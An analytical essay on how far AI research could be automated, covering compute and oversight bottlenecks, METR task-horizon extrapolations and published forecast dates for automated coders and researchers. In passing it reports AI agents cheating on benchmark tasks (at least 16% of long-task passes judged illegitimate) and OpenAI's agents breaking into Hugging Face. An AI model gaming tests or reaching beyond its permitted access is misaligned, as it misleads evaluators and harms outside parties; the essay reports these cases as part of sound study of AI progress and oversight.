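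The reply doesn't help with the automated coder, which can make up for a very weak skill by producing more elsewhere.

One reader suggested that the law might instead allow a huge speed-up, if human research is slow because people are bad at some crucial step that AI would do easily. But a single step would have to be holding up nearly all of today's research, which seems unlikely.

### What the experts at CSET couldn't settle

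Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society in July 2025 to discuss how far AI R&D could be automated. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe what they agreed on. Labs were already using their best models to build better ones, and each new generation took on work that had previously needed people. There was broad agreement that an extreme acceleration was possible and that governments and companies should prepare for it now. The participants disagreed about how likely it was, and about whether progress would speed up or level off. Behind this were several different pictures of how automation proceeds:

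| Picture | What happens as AI does more of the work | What happens to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement helps AI past the next bottleneck, and the boost over human-only research grows from 20% to 10, 100 and 1,000 times | Their involvement falls towards zero |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off early | AI takes over more of their work anyway |
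| Amdahl's law | AI does the coding and runs the experiments but can't come up with whole research programmes | They stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | They stay central, even if progress is very fast |

A lab's leaders could have little need for staff even if AI fails to produce an intelligence explosion, the scenario that people who worry about AI replacing researchers usually have in mind. Progress would be disappointing, but dismissing people might not slow it much further.

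Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence can show in advance which picture is right, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. In 2025 AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. AI has since become far better at using computers, which favours the fast-progress view on this bottleneck. People who expect slow progress can still reply that AI takes over the tasks that are easiest to describe and mark, so quick progress on those only means reaching the hard ones sooner.

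The tasks that are hard to automate are what the report calls "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, depend on a lot of context, involve other people, or lack a clear measure of success. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for coming up with research ideas or setting strategy, and they warn that there may be little sign of progress on such work until shortly before full automation. Hiring and firing may not be much of an early sign either, since a lab could stop relying on its researchers well before it stopped employing them.

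### Judging ideas when compute is scarce

People who doubt that AI can replace researchers most often point to judgement about ideas. In March 2026 Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that AI could do experiments over a weekend that used to take him a week of coding, but he wouldn't let it "take the reins and design the whole thing", The Decoder reports. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote. This is weaker evidence, because a research plan is short and would be a small fraction of the text even if agents did all the planning.

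In the invented example, "one fifth of human speed" could mean that AI needs five attempts to find an idea that works where a good researcher needs one. Whether a lab can run the extra attempts depends on how much compute it has, and experiments already use most of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, while the other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. Running the agents also takes compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

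A shortage of compute slows a lab down with or without its staff, so on its own it doesn't make anyone necessary. It can even make people matter less. Suppose that half of the original 100 days were spent waiting for experiments to run, and that the other 50 split as before, into 45 days of work that AI does well and 5 that it does badly. A round now takes 56.5 days with staff and 76.5 without them. Losing the staff makes the lab 26% slower instead of 75%, so it almost passes the 25% test with the same AI, because the wait for chips is equally long either way.

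If AI chose experiments so badly that it had to run twice as many, however, the wait would double to 100 days and losing the staff would slow the lab by 55%. A compute shortage therefore makes most of the staff easier to replace, but the few with excellent judgement much harder.

Nobody knows how well extra research labour can make up for a lack of compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to estimate this as inconclusive. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. To learn about dismissals, it would be more useful to ask how much progress they would make with half the researchers.

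More chips could also make up for worse judgement. In a September essay on OpenAI's website, Pachocki attributes progress in AI mainly to growth in computing power. OpenAI came to this view around 2017 and then focused on a few research directions whose results improved reliably with scale. If he is right, a lab that lost its best researchers could still improve its AI by adding chips.

Chips also move easily between projects. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. If staff refuse to work on one model, the lab may use the chips for another.

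### Knowledge nobody has written down

Every lab has people who know why an old piece of code mustn't be changed or which cluster fails under load. OpenAI's agents are already replacing some of the help these people give. Attendance at office hours is falling, and researchers are posting fewer requests for technical support in one of the main internal channels. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone.

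Toner and colleagues point out that a model can use only what was in its training data or what someone supplies for the task, whereas an employee keeps learning for years. But a lab can make up for much of this weakness by giving agents its records and asking employees to write down what they know while they still work there.

Unwritten knowledge is one of the weaker reasons to expect people to stay necessary. It could matter more in rare emergencies, which leave few records. And if agents learned partly from colleagues' past answers, they will have less to learn from the next time the lab changes its systems if few people still post in the support channel. Staff who expect to lose their jobs might be reluctant to supply the missing information.

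### Checking the work

Agents' success rates are uneven, and people have to find the failures. If checking a piece of work takes a person a tenth of the time it once took to do it, the lab can work at most ten times as fast, however fast its agents are. Researchers already find it hard to understand everything that AI produces. Toner and colleagues expect more automated research to produce fewer results that people can read and to give people less time to read them.

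Human checking is a bottleneck that a lab's leaders can partly control, unlike a skill the AI lacks. Competition gives them a reason to tell people to check less, which will speed up the lab until the missed mistakes start causing problems.

Computers can do some of the checking, and Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run more efficiently, where the result is easy to measure. Testing a new basic design for a model takes far more. They think this will produce growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the process and then stalls. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55% of what it was, but no further improvement to that process could bring it below 50%. This is Amdahl's law again, with compute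 in place of time. Some improvements also have their own limits. For example, code that already gets half the possible work out of a chip can at most double in speed.

A period of rapid progress would be a risky time to judge whether a lab still needs its staff, because the progress might be about to slow down.

### Watching the agents

Running many more agents has created work for people. Documented work on safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase among its major research areas. Some of the growth came from new hires and some from researchers switching to this work. Growth sped up significantly after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Teams may have become more careful about documenting safety work, so the true increase could be smaller.

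As OpenAI's agents did more of the research, the company needed more people to make them safe. This is good evidence that automating some work can create more work for people. It doesn't show that the need will last, because AI may learn to do the safety work too.

Oversight could still limit how fast AI development proceeds. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes Pachocki's view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If labs act on this view, the people who make AI safe will determine how fast the labs can scale.

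But a leader can choose to ignore safety staff. A training run stops if it breaks and nobody can fix it, but it continues if nobody is watching it, perhaps faster than before. So safety staff are necessary only if the leader fears what unwatched agents might do or someone else requires the leader to keep watching them. Even then, the leader may come to trust AI overseers instead.

### Whether AI can outgrow the bottlenecks

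If AI kept getting better at improving itself, it might overcome all of these bottlenecks within a few years. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback would have to be. Better algorithms make a model more capable, and a more capable model helps to find better algorithms. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. That happens when the product of these quantities is greater than 1:

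- **Return to research:** the percentage by which algorithms improve for each 1% of extra research effort. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so the estimate is 1.
- **Effect of algorithms on capability:** about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. This means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points.
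- **Effect of capability on research:** how much each extra point on the index adds to research productivity.

The last of these is the least certain, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would have to be. For the product to reach 1, each point has to make research at least 15% more productive, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.154 is about 1. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been roughly 9% since coding agents arrived. That gives a product of about 0.6, so progress would gradually slow down without more people or chips. At 14 points a year, research would become 3.3 times as productive after a year with a 9% gain per point, or about 7 times with 15%.

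The figure seems to be rising. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that its Claude Mythos Preview model raised productivity roughly fourfold, and by the autumn employees using its best internal model estimated a twelvefold gain. If about seven index points separated the two models, productivity rose by about 17% per point, which is just over the threshold. This isn't enough to conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because the seven-point gap is a guess and the self-reported estimates may not be comparable. But it shows that small changes in the inputs can reverse the result.

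In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and his co-author Whitfill call the calculation very loose and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a reliable figure wouldn't show whether a lab needs its staff, because the calculation holds the number of people constant. AI might replace everyone even if the figure were below 15%, though the lab would then have to keep buying chips to maintain its pace. The pace alone might not show how strong the feedback is. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements can start to amplify one another before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid without that amplification.

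## Extrapolating task horizons to the milestones

Estimates of how strongly AI research accelerates itself are too imprecise to date any milestone. To get a date, forecasters usually start from the task horizon, because METR has measured it for years and it has grown quite regularly, from a few seconds in 2020 to many hours in 2026. If this growth continues, it is easy to calculate when AI could do a task that takes an engineer a year, but much harder to tell whether a lab could then do without the engineer.

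### How METR measures a horizon

METR introduced the measure in a paper by Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The current version uses 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
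2. An AI agent tries each task six times. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the chance is 80%.

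According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR judged that the best models probably had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours. With horizons of 16 and 3.1 hours, b is about 0.85. An agent on that curve would succeed at 91% of one-hour tasks and 64% of eight-hour tasks, but under 2% of tasks that take a person a year.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

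| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from January 2026 and may be slightly high, because in March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it had evaluated in March and put at 16 hours or more. It warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

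The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. In January METR found that the horizon had doubled every 197 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

METR published a further update on 20 November. The version by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is aptly titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, citing MIT Technology Review.

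### Seven doublings to a year of work

The time until the horizon reaches a required length is

doubling time × log2(required horizon / present horizon)

A work-year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 means growing 125-fold, which takes almost exactly seven doublings. Starting from Mythos Preview in March 2026, the dates are:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Date of a 2,000-hour horizon |
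|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | Late 2027 |
| 4 months | Close to METR's trend since 2023 | Mid-2028 |
| 207 days | Close to the seven months METR first reported | Early 2030 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, because they assume that 16 hours is the true horizon, a year is the right requirement, and the doubling time stays fixed.

At an 80% success rate, the starting horizon is 3.1 hours. Reaching the milestone from there takes a little over nine doublings, which at four months each gives a date of spring 2029. Requiring 80% instead of 50% therefore makes the forecast about nine months later. Even 80% may be too low for work where failure has serious consequences, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot.

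If the horizon has kept doubling at the assumed rate since March, extrapolating from today's models gives the same dates.

### Why a year?

Hardly any engineer spends a year on one indivisible task. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. A typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

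The usual reason for choosing a task length of one year is that an AI that could finish such a task would have the skills that make an experienced engineer valuable, such as planning, keeping track of a large codebase, and noticing mistakes it made two months earlier. A two-year task might require few additional skills.

But the required task horizon is a judgement, and forecasters revise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, cut his requirement for an automated coder from three work-years to one. If horizons double every four months, requiring three work-years instead of one would add about six months to the forecast.

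| Required horizon | Why someone might choose it | Date at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | Teams split big projects into pieces of about this size | End of 2026 |
| 2,000 hours (one work-year) | Kokotajlo's current requirement | Mid-2028 |
| 6,000 hours (three work-years) | Kokotajlo's earlier requirement | Early 2029 |
| 20,000 hours (ten work-years) | One year of work by someone who already knows the project | Summer 2029 |

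The first row is based on Cotra's suggestion that agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size going. Its date is too early for her argument, because agents succeed only half the time on tasks at their 50% horizon. She also doubts that agents could divide the work cleanly enough.

The last row needs explaining because the people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer or a new hire. Somebody who has worked on the same code for years may need as little as a tenth of the time, according to an estimate that Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. So a year of a lab engineer's work might correspond to as much as ten years on METR's scale.

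The requirement in the last row is 250 times the one in the first, but the forecast date is less than three years later. The date therefore depends little on the exact requirement, which is a strength of the method as long as task horizons keep doubling.

### Faster or slower than exponential

The authors of *AI 2027* thought the doublings might get quicker. In one version of their model, each takes 10% less time than the one before. Under that assumption the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, because the doubling times add up to a finite total:

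4 months × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Starting with a four-month doubling in March 2026, the horizon would reach a work-year in about 21 months, near the end of 2027, and become infinite in the summer of 2029.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous writer titotal criticized this part of the model, partly because the present horizon hardly affects the result. If Mythos Preview could do only one-minute tasks instead of two days' work, a work-year horizon would arrive more than three years later under ordinary exponential growth, but only about one year later if each doubling took 10% less time than the last. With shrinking doubling times, the data therefore have little influence on the forecast. titotal also argued that the forecasters had given too little empirical or theoretical reason for choosing such a curve.

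The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and revised their model, but they defended faster-than-exponential growth. They argued that doubling the horizon from one day to two may require several new skills, while doubling it from one year to two may require almost none. They also argued that an AI able to do everything a person can, on tasks of any length, would have an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is ever built, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point beforehand.

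That is a good reason to expect the curve to bend eventually, but not to expect it to bend now or by 10% per doubling. A plain exponential fitted METR's original data, on models released between early 2019 and March 2025, much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date).

The shorter doubling times since 2023 might be the start of such a bend, or they might partly result from how METR converts human time into difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks using 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models of 2023 and 2024 passed through this easier range, which makes any trend starting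 there look faster.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of an hour, was already past the easy stretch. From its release to that of Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon doubled about every 113 days. Using Mythos Preview as the end point instead gives a doubling time of about 96 days. Both are much shorter than seven months, though two-point comparisons are very sensitive to error in either model's score.

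Epoch AI's index of benchmark results provides another rough check. Naam reports a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with each five-point rise in the index. Epoch estimates that frontier models gain 14 points a year, which would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months. This supports the middle row of the table of dates.

Growth might also slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written in response to METR's January figures, estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a lab trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Labs could expand this training very quickly while it used only a small part of their compute, but once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as their total compute. The post forecasts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If the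 doubling time rose from four months to seven at the end of 2026, a work-year horizon would arrive around September 2029 instead of mid-2028.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of serious obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. But METR wasn't confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the investigation. Sources also disagree about what has been driving the company's progress. METR is sure that the recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in compute. According to Naam's summary of their analysis, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they're right, the pace of progress depends partly on how long the company can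 keep increasing its spending.

### Too few long tasks

A curve extrapolated to 2,000 hours should be based on many long tasks. The January version of METR's task suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the other 26.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left to test its limits. The interval for its task horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. David Rein of METR says of such results in Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee points out that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore be a statistical accident.

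In January, Cotra guessed that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be less than about 15 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. Cotra concluded in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast had been much too conservative, but warned readers not to take the 12-hour figure literally.

In June, METR tried to measure the task horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider the figures robust. So for several months, the latest value forecasters could extrapolate from was a lower bound for a model evaluated in March.

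Cheating adds to the uncertainty. According to Metavert, METR judged that at least 16% of the runs its scoring program had passed on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. If an agent appears to succeed on half its 16-hour tasks but 16% of those successes are fake, its real success rate is 42%, and its real 50% horizon on the curve above is about 11 hours. METR's reviewers correct the cheating they find, so cheating inflates the published figures only when the reviewers miss it.

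Even the choice of tasks affects the forecast. When METR replaced its old task set with the current one, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with only small changes to the models and software used. Over seven doublings, that brings the forecast date forward by eight months. The new estimate is only just within the old one's margin of error.

The writer Nathan Witkin also objects, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR timed a very small group of people, drawn largely from its staff's own circles. If they were unusually fast or slow, every horizon would be wrong. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the attempts in which people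 failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

A factor of 2.3 shifts the dates by only about five months if task horizons double every four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one bias, that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the hard tasks look shorter than they should, and recent models have improved faster than the chart shows.

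### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Witkin's other objection, that METR's tasks differ from real work, is more serious when applied to a real lab. The tasks have clear instructions, and a program can score them. None involves other agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and few carry a large penalty for a mistake. An engineer looking after a large training run has to share the machines with colleagues, and a mistake may waste days of compute.

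METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when a program scored it.

Naam has tried to measure the gap with figures from inside the companies. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. Benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are roughly 9 and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

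Some of the gap comes from measuring different people's time. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, whereas METR's testers start without that knowledge. If this accounts for a factor of ten, a factor of about three remains, which would take seven months to close if task horizons double every four months. Closing the full factor of 33 would take 20 months.

Naam's more important claim is that growth is slow as well. In September he read OpenAI's first figures, covering January to July, as flat. That reading is hard to maintain after OpenAI's November report, in which the success rate roughly doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled on four-to-eight-hour tasks between March and October. But Naam now bases his argument on the 80% level, where he finds growth from June to October far slower than the forecasts imply.

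Both descriptions can be right. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two published groups of tasks, and treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives:

| OpenAI's real tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

This calculation is crude. The 80% figures lie far outside the range of the two groups, and the close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because his figure includes an adjustment. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. Still, the calculation shows that the same data can be read as rapid progress or near stagnation.

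On these numbers, agents improved a lot at work that takes hours but still failed fairly often at short jobs, possibly because many failures on short jobs have little to do with difficulty. If a researcher's request leaves out something the agent needs to know, a better model may fail just as often. Better models would then raise the 50% horizon much more than the 80% horizon.

Extrapolating from October 2026 to a task horizon of one work-year gives late 2030 at the 50% success level and the 2040s at the 80% level. Neither date is reliable enough to plan around, particularly the second, but both are later than the benchmark date of mid-2028, which is a good reason not to treat benchmark dates as dates for real work. The 50% figures seem the better guide to whether AI is improving, and they suggest a pace not much slower than METR's. The 80% figures matter more to a leader considering dismissing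 staff, because an agent that fails one in five quarter-hour jobs steadily creates problems that somebody has to find.

### What a year-long horizon would show

Extrapolating task horizons is most useful for forecasting the automated coder. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, and this milestone requires AI to match the output of a coding staff, but not to have every skill of the best engineer. An AI with a year-long horizon on clean tasks might well reach it by doing a very large amount of work that is easy to check, though it would still need human help where a lab's real projects are too messy.

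A model's task horizon is weaker evidence about the superhuman coder milestone because it doesn't measure cost or speed. A model could have a very long horizon and still be too expensive for a lab to run in the numbers that milestone requires.

Research taste is the main problem in extrapolating task horizons to an automated AI researcher. METR's standard tasks come with a preset goal and a way to tell whether the agent has reached it. Taste is also harder to train than coding, so progress on the tasks METR can score may not carry over to taste at the same rate.

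METR's November update, as Newsroom America describes it, included some tasks closer to this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Designing evaluations is ordinary work at METR and at any frontier lab, so the first result is fairly strong evidence that AI still lacks some of the judgement AI researchers need. It doesn't show how quickly AI is improving, because a hopeless model and one that only just fell short would both produce no useful designs.

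Task length may also be the wrong measure of research taste. An experienced researcher might need only a minute to see that an experiment will fail, and that judgment can save the lab a month of compute. On METR's scale it would be a one-minute task, far easier than the longest tasks the best models can now do. An AI could have a one-year horizon and still misjudge the experiment, so forecasters who want a date for the automated AI researcher have to estimate separately how fast AI's taste is improving.

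## Published dates for each milestone, and why they differ

AI Futures Project estimates separately how fast AI is improving at coding and at research taste, then combines the two estimates in one model. Its dates for the automated AI researcher have changed a lot. In August 2026, Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, and Lifland's median was around 2030. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

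Other forecasters give later dates. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In a September paper, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others tentatively extrapolated that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the median date for artificial general intelligence was February 2033 in early September, according to a reader's comment on AI Futures Project's blog. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute published medians close to the middle of the century from its surveys of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments).

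| Milestone | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding** | | | | |
| Superhuman coder | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 2027 | A scenario, faster than some of its authors' medians |
| Superhuman coder | Lifland | April 2025 | 2030 | His model alone gave December 2028 |
| Superhuman coder | FutureSearch | April 2025 | About 75 months of progress at the 2024 rate | Counted from when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench; a sum of separate medians |
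| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Late 2029 | Unclear on deliberate slowdowns |
| Automated coder | Lifland | December 2025 | Early 2032 | The same |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | The same |
| Automated coder | Lifland | April 2026 | Mid-2030 | The same |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo and Lifland | August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April | Development as fast as is technically feasible |
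| Automated coder | Halstead | August 2026 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | The same |
| **Research** | | | | |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | Restated September 2026 | March 2028 | A target; people still supervise |
| AI that builds its successor without people | Clark | May 2026 | About 60% by the end of 2028 | Need not be fast |
| Adequacy, parity, supremacy | Cotra | Early 2026 | Around 2028, 2030 and 2031 | Worked out from rough waits of two years, two years and one year |
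| Full automation of AI R&D | Greenblatt | Early 2026 | Slightly under 30% by the end of 2028 | Losing the staff slows progress by only about 5% |
| Months-long research projects | Hinton, Bengio and others | September 2026 | Possibly by mid-2028 | Tentative extrapolation |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | August 2026 | End of 2028 | As fast as is technically feasible |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
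| Superhuman AI researcher | Zvi | November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Pacing would make it later |
| **Remote work in general** | | | | |
| "Powerful AI" | Anthropic | 2025 | By early 2027 | A company prediction |
| AI better than top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Artificial general intelligence | Metaculus | September 2026 | February 2033 | Pooled forecast |
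| Artificial general intelligence | Forecasting Research Institute | April and May 2026 | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | If it arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely |

### How the AI Futures Model gets from coding to research

The model follows a lab's effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If a lab finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, its effective compute doubles. As effective compute grows, three things happen:

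1. AI takes over more and more coding tasks, until the lab has an automated coder.
2. AI's research taste improves from below that of a typical lab researcher to above that of the best. Each experiment then yields more progress. Lifland's median guess is that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's.
3. Faster coding and better taste speed up research. That raises effective compute, which improves coding and taste again.

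The feedback in the third stage exists from the start but is weak while AI contributes little. In August the forecasters also began to account for the time a lab needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made the fastest accelerations less likely.

The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Until August, AI Futures Project based this estimate on the task horizon. It then added coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives, because the required horizon and the shape of the curve are both so uncertain. Each forecaster now gives a weight to each of the three.

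The uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of the speed-up that AI adds, grows exponentially. The time left until the automated coder is then

doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

In August Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift needed at 20. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on how much AI helps now. If present uplift were 4, the average in an Anthropic survey in April, the date would be September 2027. Kokotajlo thinks the lower bound is something like 1.04, which would give spring 2030. Raising the uplift needed from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months.

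The doubling time is also hard to estimate. Coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months across Anthropic's surveys, which would mean that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The two figures are hard to compare, though, because the first is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the second is a geometric mean. The forecasters also noticed that the model in the second survey was unusually good for its date, and correcting for that gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the real figure was longer.

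The revenue method uses the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The forecasters guess what the revenue will be when a lab reaches the milestone and extrapolate to that figure. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company assigns to its customers, and neither is strong evidence of whether AI can replace engineers.

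All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs to every method, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift calculation, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased.

Coding uplift alone doesn't take the model all the way to an automated researcher. In a July note, METR (2026) shows why with a standard formula from economics. If C is the amount of code a researcher gets, O is everything else the researcher does, and β is the share of their time that used to go into coding, then

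research output = C^β × O^(1−β)

If a researcher spends half their time coding, producing eight times as much code makes them about 2.8 times as productive, and twenty times as much makes them about 4.5 times as productive. Each further doubling of the code raises productivity by only 41%. This assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of the work, which METR calls pessimistic. In the AI Futures Model, much of AI's help with that work comes from research taste.

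### How long leaders would still need researchers

The gap between the automated coder and the automated researcher is the period in which a lab's leaders could replace their engineers but not their researchers. In August, Kokotajlo's median was slightly before mid-2028 for the coder and the end of 2028 for the researcher, a gap of a little over six months. Lifland's medians were also close together, but they are too rough to give a precise gap. *AI 2027* likewise put its milestones within months of each other.

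The November forecasts leave even less time. If the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, a lab has to develop the automated coder and then the superhuman researcher within about thirteen months. OpenAI's survey of its researchers suggests that the automated coder hasn't been reached yet. On this view, a lab's leaders might depend on researchers but not engineers for only a few months, which would be very little time to write rules about what the leaders may do without their staff.

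The gap between replacing engineers and replacing researchers might even disappear. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which found that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks whose answers can be checked. In the runs of the forecasting model that best fit the new evidence, AI typically had the taste of a median lab researcher by September 2026. If AI gets good at choosing experiments while it is still learning to finish them, researchers and engineers would become replaceable at about the same time. However, a choice of research direction takes much longer to check than an answer to one of P-Zero's tasks.

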